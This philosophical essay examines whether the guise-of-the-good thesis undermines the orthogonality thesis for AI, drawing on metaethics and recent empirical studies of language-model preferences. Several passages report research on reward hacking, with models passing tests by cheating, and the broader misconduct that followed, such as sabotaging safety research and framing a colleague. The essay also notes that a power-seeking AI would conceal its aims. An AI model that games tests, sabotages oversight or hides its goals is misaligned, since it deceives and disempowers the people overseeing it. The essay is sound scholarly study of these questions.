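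Dung treats intentionality as only one of five dimensions of agency. The others are goal-directedness, autonomy (how far the system can act and learn without outside direction), efficacy (how directly it affects the world) and planning. A chatbot that waits for a question and replies with text scores low on autonomy and efficacy, whereas one that operates a computer for hours scores higher on both.

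These dimensions help explain how a machine could be dangerous without falling under the thesis. How much it can change the world depends largely on planning and efficacy, but whether the guise of the good applies to it depends on intentionality. Dung thinks long-term planning probably goes with general intelligence, and reflecting on reasons may too. But his account doesn't require a good planner to reflect on what its plans are for.

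In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung sees something like orthogonality in current training methods. Engineers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward, provided the reward isn't too rare. Some systems trained on video games have learned to go round in circles forever because that scored more points than playing the game properly. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide range of rewards would work for training a system that is good at nearly everything.

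### Imposed ends

Other philosophers deny that machines have goals of their own. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI lacks genuine agency partly because it is rigidly confined to pre-programmed objectives. This describes a chess program better than a language model, since nobody writes a language model's preferences into its code. People also eat intentionally without having chosen to feel hunger, so having unchosen goals doesn't by itself rule out agency.

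Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, makes a fuller case, drawing on Aristotle and Aquinas to ask whether AI could have virtues. On a minimal definition, a virtue is a stable disposition to use some power well, which improves whatever has it. A program that corrects spelling might begin to recognise words outside its dictionary, and then patterns in irregular verbs. Tabaczek allows that this could count as a virtue in the minimal sense.

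But Aquinas's full account of virtue requires much more. The intellectual virtue of *understanding* includes a grasp of first principles, such as that good should be pursued and evil avoided, and Tabaczek doubts that a machine could have it. Moral virtues involve emotions. Intellect and will depend on an immaterial soul, which nobody can make out of matter alone. Finally, natural things have ends of their own, whereas engineers impose a machine's ends on it. Tabaczek calls the machine's kind of goal-directedness "teleonomy", a term from biology for behaviour that a program directs at a goal.

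Tabaczek considers the objection that a machine might develop new dispositions that its engineers didn't give it. He replies that these would still derive from what the engineers built in, and that a machine is only a collection of parts, without the unity of a living thing. A critic could answer that breeders gave sheepdogs the urge to herd, but the urge still belongs to the dogs. Tabaczek would presumably say that breeders only redirect a nature the dogs already have.

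If Tabaczek is right, the scholastic formula, as a claim about the will, doesn't apply to machines. They have an appetite for the good only in the very broad sense in which Aquinas thinks everything does. But this doesn't make them harmless. Tabaczek accepts that a medical system could have "machine" prudence, and judge treatments well without understanding what human life is for. A system that makes paperclips could presumably use the same kind of prudence to choose its mines.

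### What each version of the thesis requires

Defenders of the guise of the good disagree about what an agent must be like, so a machine might meet the conditions of one version of the thesis but not another. Two useful cases to compare are a chess program trained with rewards and a language model deployed as an agent.

On Raz's belief version, the agent must have some concept under which its action is worthwhile, such as being fun or being what a principle requires, and must act *because* it believes the concept applies. The chess program seems to fail this condition. It can assign a position a value of 0.8, but the number doesn't specify anything good about the position.

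On the surface, a language model comes much closer to being the kind of agent the thesis describes. It can explain what is kind, unfair or tactful about an action, and it can write down a plan and carry it out later, which resembles having an independent intention. But it is uncertain whether its evaluative words express beliefs that lead it to act. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a 2024 paper on whether such models have beliefs and desires, concludes that they have robust internal representations but leaves open whether they have robust dispositions to act.

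Tenenbaum's version depends less on concepts than on how the agent moves from appearances of the good to conclusions and actions. On this version, the chess program looks like a better candidate for agency. Many chess programs make a quick estimate of a position and then search through possible continuations. If the search shows that an attractive sacrifice loses, the program won't play it, even though its quick estimate of the position stays the same. Similarly, the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them.

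However, the quick estimate is a prediction of how the game will turn out. Predictions have the direction of fit of belief, whereas Tenenbaum's account requires an attitude that takes its object as good. If using the prediction to choose moves counted as taking winning as good, almost any device that chooses by comparing predictions would satisfy the thesis, and satisfying it would have little significance.

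Chess programs and language models fail to qualify as agents of the kind the thesis describes most clearly on Boyle and Lavin's account, on which an agent's good depends on its form of life. Neither maintains its own kind as cats do, since people build the computers and supply the power. A population of robots that mined ore, repaired themselves and built their successors would come closer to qualifying.

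Bostrom expects machines with almost any final goal to protect themselves as a means to that goal, because they can do more to achieve it if they still exist. But a paperclip maker would dismantle itself if its own parts were the last metal available, and it's hard to argue that it would then be doing badly as the kind of thing it is.

### Coherent preferences

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models have anything like values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. They presented pairs in both orders, recorded how often the model chose each outcome, and looked for a single set of utilities that would account for all these choices.

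They assumed that the utility of each outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time, and the further apart they are, the more consistently it chooses the one with the higher mean.

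The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

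They also tested whether models value some things as means, by describing situations that could lead to better or worse outcomes with stated probabilities. Larger models tended to value each situation according to its likely outcomes, and this pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. So the models' preferences have some of the structure of means and ends that Aquinas describes.

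This is good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently, but not that they see anything good in the outcomes they rank highly. Quinn's man with the radios could also have perfectly coherent preferences, always ranking more radios turned on above fewer. He would then have a utility function without seeing any good in what he was doing.

In one sense, a language model has utilities almost automatically. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model answers with a single token (a word or part of a word), utilities can represent its choice exactly. A model gives each possible token a score s, and the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities makes the odds of answering "A" rather than "B" equal to e^(s(A) − s(B)). Economists use the same formula to describe consumers' choices, with utilities in place of scores. The result in *Utility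 Engineering* is more substantial, because one set of utilities had to fit answers to many different questions.

Another worry is that Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models what they would prefer, and the answers may not match what the models would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports experiments in which twenty models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. This makes it less likely that such preferences are only verbal, but Quinn's man also acts on his preference, without seeing anything good in doing so.

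### Representing something as good

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for something closer to an appearance of the good. They define an evaluative representation as a representation of how favourable a thing is to the model in its current context, rather than of a descriptive property. For example, representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive.

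Researchers had two models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and used the choices to calculate a utility for each task. They then found a direction in each model's internal activity, which they call a preference vector, that predicted the utilities of tasks they hadn't used to find it. The correlation between predicted and calculated utilities was about 0.87 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B.

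Gilg and colleagues tested whether such a vector only tracks descriptive features, such as whether a task is about mathematics, by comparing 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. When Gemma was playing its usual helpful assistant role, the harmless tasks scored higher by 4.52 on average. When a prompt told it to play an evil character, the harmful tasks scored higher by 1.15. A separate model that only encodes the content of text showed no such reversal. The researchers could also move the probability that Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to about 99% by strengthening the vector on one task and weakening it on the other. The same method didn't work on Qwen.

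The vector is a very strong candidate for the attitude of taking something as good, because its score changes when the character's preferences change and can drive the character's choice. But it may represent only which task the character would pick, and not anything that counts in favour of picking it. It also separates true statements from false ones, by almost two standard deviations in Gemma. The attitude version requires taking something as good to be different from taking it as true, so a vector that responds to both may represent something more general, like acceptance.

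It is also unclear *whose* apparent good the vector would represent, because the same network produces both the evil character and the helpful assistant, and the two have different preferences. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the characters are better candidates than the model for subjects whose lives can go well or badly, because such subjects seem to need broadly consistent preferences. They don't take their results to show that models have experiences that feel good or bad.

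In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) separate a model's choice from anything it could read about the options. They extracted a pattern from the difference in a model's internal activity between short passages describing good states, such as contentment, and passages describing bad ones, such as dread. The model then wrote six passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers had it process the same text again, adding the pattern to its internal activity only during the passages about one zone. They switched the pattern off before asking the model which zone it would rather continue in.

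Every condition used the same text and differed only in the numbers that a language model stores as it reads and uses to produce later words. In five of the seven models, a stronger positive pattern made the model more likely to choose that zone, and a negative pattern made it less likely.

If we asked one of these models "Why that zone?", it couldn't truthfully name anything in the text that made the zone more attractive. The model is like Boswell's Dave, who could never say what had been good about kneeling in front of the car. Anscombe might call the hidden pattern a mental cause and deny that it gives the model a reason.

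Berg and Kaiser also asked whether the model represented the pattern as its own feeling or as a feature of the zone. When the text described someone called Maya visiting the zones, the pattern affected the model's own choice about as much. The model also predicted that a third person, who had never been to either zone, would prefer the one with the positive pattern. This fits the idea that the zone itself seems good to the model, not merely that the model felt good there. But someone who had never seen the zones would have no reason to prefer either, so the model may not be representing how things seem to anyone in particular.

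The effect was nearly absent before OLMo-2-32B learned to be an assistant. It emerged mainly in a stage of training that uses pairs of responses in which people or another system marked one as better. The pattern for good and bad states already existed by then, so this training seems to have connected it to choice. This result doesn't quite fit Butlin's contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning, because in this stage the model learns from existing pairs and doesn't try out actions.

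In a last experiment, OLMo could use a tool to remove the pattern. It did so on about 35% of turns when the pattern was strongly negative, compared with about 7% for random patterns and 4–5% for positive ones. In one conversation, it removed the pattern and wrote in the same turn that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. Many people would say that an animal that behaved like this disliked its state. Berg and Kaiser agree that their models share this much with animals, but say that it doesn't settle whether the models experience anything. Nor does it settle whether OLMo saw any good in removing the pattern, since an animal can escape from pain without thinking of escape as good.

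### Calling misconduct acceptable

Researchers have also studied what happens when developers change how they describe an action to a model. One such action is reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in a task, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to do this in training also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When a prompt during training described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but didn't begin to misbehave in these other ways.

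Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same effect. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then put the trained models in situations that invited misconduct, including one where a model could frame a human colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models that hadn't, unless the training prompt included a statement such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Golechha and colleagues, however, saw no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

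The simplest explanation of the effect does not require the guise of the good. In the text from which models learn, cheating often appears alongside other misconduct, so training a model to cheat may strengthen the other misconduct too. A prompt that calls the cheating acceptable could weaken this association without the model's seeing the cheating as good or bad. The guise of the good offers a more complex explanation, on which the model takes itself to be doing something permissible when the prompt allows the cheating and something wrong when it doesn't, and learns a different lesson in each case. Anscombe's point that an action is intentional only under some descriptions seems to apply here too.

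Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model a lasting *belief* that reward hacking is acceptable. Before training it on programming problems, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then showed the belief on ordinary tests. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it under hostile questioning, and judged its own cheating more favourably. Yet after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined measure of misconduct, runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

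Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create new associations but do not easily override existing ones. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views led models to adopt those views once they had learned to cheat.

The experiment gives a reason to doubt that we can learn what seems good to a model by asking it. The model that had read the documents could say what was good about reward hacking and defend it in argument, but this apparent belief didn't have the effect that a single sentence in a prompt had.

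## What would take an agent from apparent goods to real ones

Someone who accepts that paperclips could seem good to a machine may still doubt that they would keep seeming good to a very intelligent one. People sometimes discover that what they have been pursuing is worthless and give it up, and a mind better than ours at finding things out would presumably be better at discovering this too. The guise of the good seems to support this reasoning, because an agent that pursues things as good has some reason to care whether they really are.

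Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. An agent pursues only what seems good to it in some respect.
2. There are truths about what is good, and they don't depend on what any agent happens to want.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent finds these truths.
4. Finding them changes what seems good to the agent, so that real goods seem good and worthless things stop seeming good.
5. What now seems good moves the agent to act, and no rival appearance wins.

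If all five premises are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent pursues what is really good. The guise of the good is the first premise, and the other four need independent support.

### What the thesis contributes

Together, the first and fourth premises imply that if the machine discovers that paperclips are worthless, and they stop seeming good to it in any respect, it can't go on pursuing them. But the guise of the good thesis doesn't imply that it will pursue anything else. The fifth premise therefore depends on the converse thesis, that agents want whatever seems good to them. Without the converse, the machine might come to see great value in human lives and still do nothing.

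Even a machine that knew all the truths about value might not stop making paperclips. It would know that a paperclip has some value, since paperclips hold paper together. An agent can pursue anything that seems good to it in *some* respect, so the machine could learn that a paperclip is worth far less than a person and still keep making them. To conclude that it would stop, we would need a comparative principle such as Davidson's, on which an agent who judges one thing better than another also wants it more.

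In his encyclopedia entry, Tenenbaum considers why anyone would accept Davidson's principle. Someone's judgement that one option is better is usually enough to explain why she chose it, without adding that she also strongly desired it. But Tenenbaum thinks this supports at most the weaker claim that, in normal cases, someone who judges an action good overall has *some* desire to do it. A machine that judged it good overall to spare people might then have some desire to spare them but a stronger desire for paperclips.

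According to Orsi's survey, *The Guise of the Good*, Graham Oddie and Tenenbaum accept the converse thesis because they identify desires with appearances of the good. Raz, by contrast, thinks someone can believe an action has value without intending to do it, just as someone can believe a dog is dangerous without fearing it.

The converse is most plausible as a claim about appearances, but an intelligent agent that discovers a truth acquires a belief. This makes the fourth and fifth premises hard to defend on the same reading of "seems good". If the phrase refers to an appearance, then on Oddie's and Tenenbaum's view the agent will at least want whatever seems good to it. But the fourth premise is then doubtful, because appearances can persist after we learn that they are wrong, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. If the phrase refers to a belief, the fourth premise is almost trivial, since an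 agent that finds out that lives are valuable thereby believes it. But the fifth premise is then doubtful, because an agent can believe that something is good without being moved by it. Tenenbaum mentions depression and accidie, a kind of listlessness, as apparent examples.

A defender could reply that a judgement about what is good can lead to action without any prior desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think this. On this view, to judge something good is partly to be disposed to bring it about. This would help with the first half of the fifth premise but not the second, because the agent may have other dispositions that are stronger, as akratic people do.

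The converse thesis also doesn't guarantee *moral* motivation. Tenenbaum distinguishes it from motivational internalism, roughly the view that anyone who judges an action morally right is motivated to do it. An agent might judge that sparing people is morally good without thinking that it is good, just as someone can judge a move to be good chess without caring about chess. So the truths the machine discovers have to be about what is good without qualification.

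### Costa's Thomist argument

Gonçalo Costa, who writes an online course on the philosophy of Aquinas, defends a version of the whole argument in *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*. He begins with films such as *The Terminator*, in which a machine becomes far more intelligent than people and decides to exterminate them. Costa thinks these films depend on a mistake he calls voluntarism, the view that the will settles what to want without any reason and the intellect only works out how to get it.

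Costa follows Aquinas in reversing this order. We can't want anything without first knowing it, so the intellect judges what is good and the will follows. Reason can grasp objective moral truths, such as that exterminating the human race is intrinsically evil. Costa thinks a healthy person can see this by intuition. A machine with reason superior to ours would see it far more clearly, and so would never wipe us out.

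Costa needs more than the scholastic formula to reach this conclusion, and also relies on the doctrine that the will naturally and necessarily wants the supreme good and beatitude, or perfect happiness. An agent therefore necessarily wants whatever it sees as necessary to its beatitude. This is only a limited form of the converse thesis, because Costa says we want other goods contingently. So the machine would have to be the kind of thing that seeks beatitude and see sparing humanity as necessary to its beatitude.

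Costa says that the will follows the intellect "assuming that we are not dominated by our passions". Even if this proviso matters less for a machine because it has no hunger or rage to overcome, a Thomist can't infer good conduct from a superior intellect and the absence of passion. Aquinas believed that angels have no bodies, and so no bodily passions, and that they understand far more than people do, yet some of them still turned away from God.

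Costa's reassurance about artificial intelligence also leaves out the machines he thinks can exist. He argues that no machine could be truly intelligent, because matter can't acquire an intellectual soul, and that a truly intelligent machine would be harmless anyway. He concludes that he can rest easy. But if the machines that can exist have no intellect, they can't grasp the moral law, and his argument doesn't rule out that they could do great harm.

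*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar argument without the theology. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, then the AI will align with objective values whatever its designers want. The comparison with mathematics gives some support to the claim that an intelligent machine would discover moral truths, but less to the claim that it would act on them. The paper itself contrasts moral laws, which we can break, with physical laws, which we can't. If an agent can break a moral law, it can presumably do so knowingly.

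### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligent" to mean good at planning and prediction, and it isn't obvious that a machine with these skills would discover anything about value. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligent machines can't consistently use the word only in this sense.

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.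 If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon also doubt that either meaning would work for both premises. A chess program that knows only about the board threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it needs electricity or that it could win by harming its opponents. They describe this as moving to a wider frame. An adult playing chess with a small child can do the same when she sees that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and lets the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its frame enough to include the electricity supply would not also consider whether winning is worthwhile.

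Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary superintelligent Go player. People who fear such a machine expect it to have thoughts like "I can win if I pay the human a bribe", and to rob a bank for the money. But they don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this line between the thoughts the machine can have and those it can't is arbitrary.

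Müller and Cannon are probably right that a machine able to outwit humanity could also think about its goals. But people who reflect on their goals don't always improve them, and the machine would still have to act on its conclusions. Müller and Cannon recognise that someone could repair the argument for existential risk by supposing that the machine has moral insight but lacks moral motivation. They respond that this would need a defence, and question whether a superintelligent machine without motivation is possible, or would be dangerous. This isn't quite the right worry, because a machine with no *moral* motivation might still want very much to win at Go.

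### Häggström's three conditions

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that a person can, but it doesn't follow that it would *accept* the thought. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because this is false. If the Go player uses "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", then it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, and a sufficiently intelligent Go player would realise this.

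Häggström thinks an agent whose goal is to make paperclips would normally decide against switching to the goal of protecting ecosystems. It would need a criterion for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't switched yet, it would judge them by how many paperclips would result. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and can read its code. The captor threatens to smash the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the captor offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker then rewrites its own final goal for the sake of paperclips.

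But Häggström gives "better" a meaning close to Hobbes's, which most modern defenders of the guise of the good would reject. If the good is instead the formal aim of action, the machine could ask whether paperclips are good without asking how many paperclips the answer would produce. The thesis therefore allows a kind of reflection that Häggström's machine can't do, though it doesn't guarantee that such reflection ends in the truth.

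Häggström anticipates the complaint that he has assumed subjectivism about value. He had already discussed moral realism as a possible weakness of this theory of AI motivation in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). In his reply to Müller and Cannon, he lists three conditions that would together make a superintelligent machine moral:

- *Moral realism*: there is an objectively true morality.
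- *Moral cognitivism*: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is. (Philosophers more often use this term for the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false.)
- *Moral internalism*: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality is compelled to act in accordance with it.

He calls the combination "the Moral Realism Tall Order" and accepts that, if it is true, most of his argument about the paperclip maker fails. He also admits that it would be somewhat circular to reply that a machine that gave up paperclips was never really a paperclip maximiser, because this assumes that machines can have such stable final goals.

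His first two conditions correspond to the second and third premises of the argument from the guise of the good. His internalism covers the last two premises and is much stronger than what philosophers usually call internalism. Ordinary internalists claim only that a moral judgement brings some motivation, and many think other motives can defeat that motivation.

In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. The argument needs both views, and these figures are compatible with an overlap as small as 7%. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism. In the online essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a moral realist puts the probability of realism at about 85% and accepts that the argument against orthogonality fails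 without it.

Even if a machine did converge on the true morality, people might not survive. Häggström uses Bostrom's example in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. A machine that followed it would have strong reason to convert all available matter into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are very unlikely to be the best arrangement, so the machine would replace us. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests setting aside one galaxy for people and converting the rest.

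We might also be wrong about which morality is true. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the idea that evolution shaped our moral beliefs to help our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true. If so, a machine that found the truth about value might act in ways we would find monstrous. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments make it harder even to state the problem of how to give an AI the right values.

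Häggström also describes a possibility between orthogonality and full convergence, which Stuart Armstrong suggested to him. We can think of a machine's final goal as changing over time and perhaps eventually settling. If orthogonality holds, the machine could settle on almost any goal, whereas the Tall Order allows only one. But there might be a moderate number of stable goals, some much better than others. The goal the machine settled on would then depend on its starting point, so its designers would need to know which starting points lead to the better goals.

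### Petersen on learning what one is after

Häggström's machine can compare two goals by counting paperclips only if it knows what counts as a paperclip. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that the instruction "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy they would snap at first use. It also doesn't settle whether something is still a paperclip if no paper is left for it to hold and nobody is left to use it. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less of a threat.

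Programmers couldn't answer all such questions in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to *learn* its final goal. This seems impossible because of a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. To learn something, an agent needs a standard for judging whether it has got things right. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it changes its goal without any standard, the change is arbitrary, and the machine hasn't learned anything.

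Petersen's solution is to make coherence the standard. The machine adjusts its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision. People seem to do something like this. When Scrooge comes to care more about good cheer than money, we could say he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it. But "happiness" is so vague that he also has to work out what he wants.

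The guise of the good suggests another way out of Hume's dilemma. Truth is a standard for beliefs, but people can learn from evidence without a prior belief about truth. Similarly, if the good is the formal aim of action, it could be a standard for final goals without being a deeper final goal. But like coherence, this explains only how an agent could learn a final goal, not why it would learn a good one. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could try to maximise suffering.

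Petersen thinks a superintelligent machine would avoid Caligula's fate because of what it would believe about personal identity. He begins with Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense schedules a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must be able to cooperate with its future selves.

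Software can copy itself and change bodies, so a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a distinct successor that shared its goals. Bostrom suggests that we might identify such agents by "teleological threads", which connect them through their goals. Petersen extends these connections to an agent's predecessors, which for a machine include its designers. A machine built to make paperclips would therefore ask why its designers wanted them, to find out what its own goal is. The designers also have predecessors, and there are no sharp lines between their goals and other people's. The machine would then look for coherence among everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

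The early part of this argument is the strongest. If the machine works out that it wanted useful paperclips all along, it needs no extra motive to make them, so Petersen largely avoids the problem of how knowledge of value could motivate an agent. The step to everyone's goals is much weaker. Two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as childhood and old age do. And while a machine has a reason to want its successors to share its goal, because they will then help achieve it, this gives it no reason to serve its predecessors, even if it knows what they wanted.

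Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip completely, down to the alloy and the size of every bend, the machine might have nothing left to learn.

### Knowing without caring

Dung concedes more to the convergence argument than Häggström does. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. The physicist Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. Dung grants that a superintelligent machine might be the best in the world at saying what one ought to do, and might write the best papers in ethics, but he denies that this would change what it wanted.

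Dung's reason is close to Häggström's. Someone who wants her football team to win would harm that goal if she stopped wanting it, because she might then join the other side. A machine with a single final goal would likewise have no motive to revise it, even if it could. People do revise their goals, but Dung suggests that their final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. A hunger striker fits this suggestion reasonably well, since she refuses food but is still hungry. Scrooge fits it less well, unless some unchanging drive explains both his love of money and his later generosity.

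Dung then considers whether moral internalism could link moral knowledge to motivation. He assumes a strong version for the sake of argument, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligent machine knows them, it seems to follow that the machine would be motivated to act morally.

Dung replies that this misunderstands internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what moral judgements cause. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and not care at all about following it. Strong internalists can accept that such a person could exist. They would say that when she tells someone what he ought to do, she isn't making a sincere moral judgement, perhaps because she doesn't fully grasp the word "ought". Internalism likewise allows for a machine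 that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, and implies only that what the machine said wasn't a genuine moral judgement.

The same applies to an attempt to make the converse thesis true by definition. Suppose a philosopher stipulates that nobody *sees* a thing as good unless she is drawn to it. The machine may then be able to explain perfectly well why human lives matter, but if it isn't drawn to protect them, it doesn't see their value. The stipulation replaces the gap between seeing a thing as good and wanting it with a gap between knowing that it is good and seeing it as good.

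A defender could insist that the indifferent professor does fail to understand something. Perhaps nobody can fully understand what is bad about agony without being moved by it. A superintelligent machine surpasses people in every kind of understanding, so it would have this kind too. Dung thinks that whatever the professor lacks is independent of her intelligence, but this isn't obvious if understanding agony partly consists in being moved by it. Still, this would show only that an unmoved machine isn't superintelligent in this demanding sense. It could still be better than any human at engineering and strategy.

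Dung concludes that to undermine orthogonality, someone would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities unless it already has certain final goals. Intelligence may tend to cause good goals even if orthogonality is true.

### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, so proving it wouldn't show how often they occur. Similarly, it is possible for a healthy adult to have no interest in other people, but this doesn't show how many such adults there are. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says that training a very capable system doesn't *guarantee* that it will have any particular final goal, including the objective moral good. The system may still be fairly likely to have a decent one.

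Which final goals are possible for an agent can also depend on its environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a strong version of orthogonality, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in every environment, from a weak version, on which almost every pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paperclip maker that gives in to a more powerful AI is a counterexample only to the strong version.

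Some apparent objections to orthogonality are better understood as claims about likelihood. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to other features depend on each other. If Railton is right, a system that became highly intelligent would normally acquire some moral sensitivity, and engineers couldn't easily remove it without damaging other abilities. As Dung notes, the hypothesis is strictly compatible with orthogonality, but it would make a brilliant paperclip maker much less likely.

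Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that orthogonality "does not apply" to language models, because they learn values and knowledge together from human writing. If we ask a language model to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". Heylighen thinks there is no chance that a model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production would propose using human flesh as a raw material.

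Heylighen also gives a more general reason to expect intelligence and values to go together. No agent can examine every possible course of action. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are around 4 × 10^88 sequences. A machine that judged every step only by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish calculating. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore almost everything, and Heylighen thinks it uses its values to judge what is relevant.

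This argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to decide what deserves its attention, but not that it needs human values. Chess programs play far better than people by using learned estimates of which positions are promising, and those estimates contain nothing about kindness. A paperclip maker could similarly learn which mines and machines are promising.

Heylighen's point about training on human writing is better evidence about what current methods tend to produce. But human writing also describes cruelty and fraud in detail, and a prompt can make a language model play an evil character whose preferences favour harmful tasks. Further training can change what a model does, too. Heylighen warns that developers who forced a language model to maximise a single quantity would invite the disasters he otherwise thinks unrealistic. So the likelihood of bad goals depends partly on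 what developers choose to do, not only on how intelligent their systems become.

This likelihood is also hard to measure by asking the systems. In an example from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a language model was asked what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused at once, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This is good evidence that such a system wouldn't misunderstand its instructions as crudely as the machines in some thought experiments do, but weaker evidence about what it would pursue. Dung's indifferent professor would also have given the right answer, and the same paper points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have little to gain by telling us.
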